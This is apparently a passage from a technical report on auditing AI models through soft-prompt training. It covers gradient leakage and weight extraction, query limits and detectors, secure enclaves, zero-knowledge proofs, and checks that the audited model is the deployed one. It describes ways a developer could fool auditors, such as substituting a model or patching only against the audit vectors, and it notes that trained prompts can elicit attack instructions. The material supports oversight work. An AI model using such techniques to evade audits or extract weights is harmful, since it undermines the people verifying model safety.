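Granting the access that a soft prompt requires removes the first of these obstacles. It also removes the last if the developer returns precise gradients. The other three remain and are probably more serious.

An audit of 100 runs returns about 12 billion gradient numbers, more than the 7 billion weights of the model in the example, but this doesn't settle whether someone could recover the weights from them. Successive gradients in a run are very similar, and recovery would also require a method for working back to the weights. There is no known case of anyone rebuilding a large language model this way, and no proof that it's impossible.

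Training an imitation seems the more realistic threat, though customers can already do that with ordinary answers. Oksuz and colleagues therefore propose measuring only the additional leak:

extra leakage = attacker's success with gradients − attacker's success without them

Everything else, including the number of queries, stays the same. A developer could measure the risk of copying before an audit by giving its own security team the gradients from a practice run on a smaller model and asking them to build a copy of that model.

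### What the safeguards cost the audit

A developer could reduce the precision of the gradients. Training can work even if the auditor receives only the sign of each entry, which reduces an update from about 655,000 bits to 41,000. It may become slower or less stable, though, so the auditor should first try it on a model known to have the ability. It is unclear how well this would protect the model. Milli and colleagues found that averaging gradients over nearby inputs, which blurs them, made practically no difference to the attacker.

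Adding noise to the outputs has a similar problem. Carlini and colleagues say that enough noise would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. The noise would also make it harder for an auditor to check a gradient, because the check compares two nearly equal losses.

Query limits can ruin an audit if the developer sets them without looking at the auditor's plan. A hundred runs of 3,000 updates require 300,000 gradients. At a limit of 10,000 a day, that takes 30 days, which is longer than the Code of Practice's 20 business days. Limits work badly on a public interface because an attacker can open many accounts. An auditor has one account and a contract, so the developer can set a total for the whole audit and ask for an explanation if the auditor exceeds it.

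An automatic detector of suspicious queries would probably flag the auditor at once, since training an input looks much like an attack. The developer would have to switch the detector off for that account or set it to allow the agreed pattern of queries.

Logging the auditor's activity is another compromise. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected and what they did, using temporary accounts, and limiting access to what the task requires. Times and data volumes alone would show if an auditor downloaded far more than planned. A third party could keep the full record sealed and open it only if a copy of the model turns up elsewhere.

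Developers and auditors will still disagree about some requests. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights is unlikely to be dangerous to share, while the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct parameters. They suggest a procedure in which a developer can object to a specific request and someone else decides.

### Audits that protect both sides

The arrangements described so far mostly protect the developer. The auditor has secrets too, especially the held-out questions, which lose their value if the developer trains on them. Bucknall and colleagues (2025) use the term "mutual privacy" for protecting both sides.

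A secure enclave is the more practical option. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The developer and auditor first inspect the program that will run inside it. The developer then loads the encrypted weights, and the auditor loads the encrypted examples. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program and the data it loaded. If the whole training loop runs inside the enclave, the gradients never leave it. The auditor gets the vectors and scores, and the developer learns nothing about the questions beyond what the agreed program releases.

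A gradient is an ordinary calculation, so an enclave that can run the model can also train a soft prompt, provided it has enough protected memory. For a trillion-weight model, the protection would have to cover 25 or more graphics cards and the connections between them. Charnock and colleagues say that enclaves and similar tools probably need to become more efficient on large calculations and easier to operate. They also say that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time. Security researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclave hardware.

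Zero-knowledge proofs let an auditor verify results mathematically, without trusting a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then returns each result with a proof that the committed weights produced it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues (2024), whom Charnock and colleagues cite, work on audits of this type. Producing a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it verifies, so proving 3,000 forward and backward runs of a large language model isn't currently practical.

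An auditor could instead ask for proofs of a random sample, such as 30 of 3,000 gradients, chosen after the developer has committed to all of them. If a tenth of the gradients were false, the auditor would have about a 4% chance of picking none of the false ones. Proving only the final test on held-out questions would take even less computation, since that test needs no gradients. If the vectors work there, it hardly matters whether some of the gradients used to train them were wrong. If the search fails, however, a proof of the final test isn't enough, because false gradients could have caused the failure.

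Neither technique reduces what the results reveal. An attacker can learn as much about the weights from a gradient that comes with a proof as from one without, and an enclave that releases every gradient leaks as much as an ordinary interface. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists outside access to models, verifiable audits and the verification of model properties as unsolved. So far, gradient experiments on models with hundreds of billions of weights have been publicly documented only with ordinary remote execution, which requires the auditor to trust whoever runs the computers.

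### Is the audited model the one customers use?

A developer could pass an audit by presenting a model with fewer flaws than the one it sells, either deliberately or because an engineer loaded last month's version by mistake.

Version records are the simplest safeguard. Before the audit, the developer gives the auditor a hash of the weights file. A hash is a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. This stops the developer from later claiming that it submitted a different file. But an auditor without the weights can't recalculate the hash, and the hash doesn't show which file the customer servers loaded. Attestation could solve both problems if the customer servers also ran in protected hardware.

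#### Comparing outputs

The auditor can also send the same prompts to the audited model and the product and compare the answers. These may differ even if the weights are identical, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the graphics card, the software and how many requests the server processes together. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. If a server stores token scores in this format, a difference of one step changes a token's odds by about 13%. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

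To check whether the product matches the audited model, it's better to compare the first token of their answers over many prompts than to compare long answers. The auditor should first run the prompts on the audited model several times, on different machines if possible, to see how much its outputs vary. Only a difference between the audited model and the product that exceeds this variation is suspicious.

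If the product returns only text, the auditor needs a statistical test to check that it runs the audited model. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time, a rate the auditor knows exactly from the audit interface, and a substitute would answer "yes" 55% of the time. The auditor then needs about 760 answers from the product for an 80% chance of noticing the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using many different questions is safer, because a substitute may match the audited model on any one of them. The auditor should ask through ordinary customer accounts, because otherwise the developer could send the audited model's answers to the auditor and another model's to everyone else.

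These comparisons work only if both models receive the same input. The product adds standing instructions and may choose tokens differently from the audit interface, so the auditor needs the product's instructions and token-selection settings to reproduce them there.

#### Compressed versions

Carlini and colleagues say that companies typically store large production models with only 4 or 8 bits per weight to save memory. If the auditor trained vectors on a 16-bit version, the developer can correctly object that customers use a model with different weights. Rounding the weights is unlikely to remove an ability as broad as planning an attack on a power station, but it might stop a particular set of vectors from working. The auditor should therefore also test the finished vectors on the compressed version, which requires the ability to input embeddings but no access to gradients.

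That test is also a good check of whether the two models are the same. A soft prompt fits one model's embedding space, so if the vectors give nearly the same loss on the production server, the two models must at least be closely related, though they may still differ in some fine-tuning. The last layer could provide another check, since an auditor with enough token scores can test whether both models' scores are combinations of the same columns of that layer's weight matrix. Here too, a match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because a developer can retrain the other layers and leave the last one unchanged.

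### Who keeps the trained inputs?

A successful audit of the power station model produces a small file that makes the model explain how to attack a power station. Outsiders can't use the file while the weights are secret and the product accepts only text. If the developer releases the weights or somebody steals them, the file saves an attacker the work of training a prompt. A trained input made of words is more dangerous from the start, because anybody can type it into the product and it may also work on other companies' models.

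Carlini and colleagues' attack is a useful precedent. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights, confirmed the results with the company, and then deleted all data from the attack. At OpenAI's request they didn't publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models, and they chose not to extract those models' last layers. They also warned other companies whose services might be vulnerable, and worked with the affected companies to add defences before publishing.

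An auditor can follow most of this but shouldn't delete everything. If the developer disputes the finding, a second auditor has to run the same vectors, and a regulator may need them as evidence. The developer also shouldn't hold the only copy. The regulator could reasonably keep the vectors encrypted, and the auditor could print their hash in the report so that nobody can replace them unnoticed.

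The developer needs enough information to fix the problem, but if it has the vectors, it could train the model to resist those particular vectors and leave the ability in place. The auditor should therefore withhold some questions and, after the repair, train new vectors from different random starts.

The model's answers can be more harmful than the vectors. In many audits, multiple-choice questions are enough to show that the model has the knowledge, so nobody has to produce or store working instructions. If the auditor needs full answers, the developer can keep them on its own computers and release only the scores.

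The finished prompt from a deletion audit may contain the records that the company promised to delete. In the earlier example, the auditor trained vectors on the account numbers of 500 customers who had asked for erasure. A ten-digit number takes about 33 bits, so ten vectors could hold nearly 1,500 such numbers if each vector can hold as much as Kuratov and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B. The auditor therefore has to protect the prompt like a customer file and erase it once the dispute is over.
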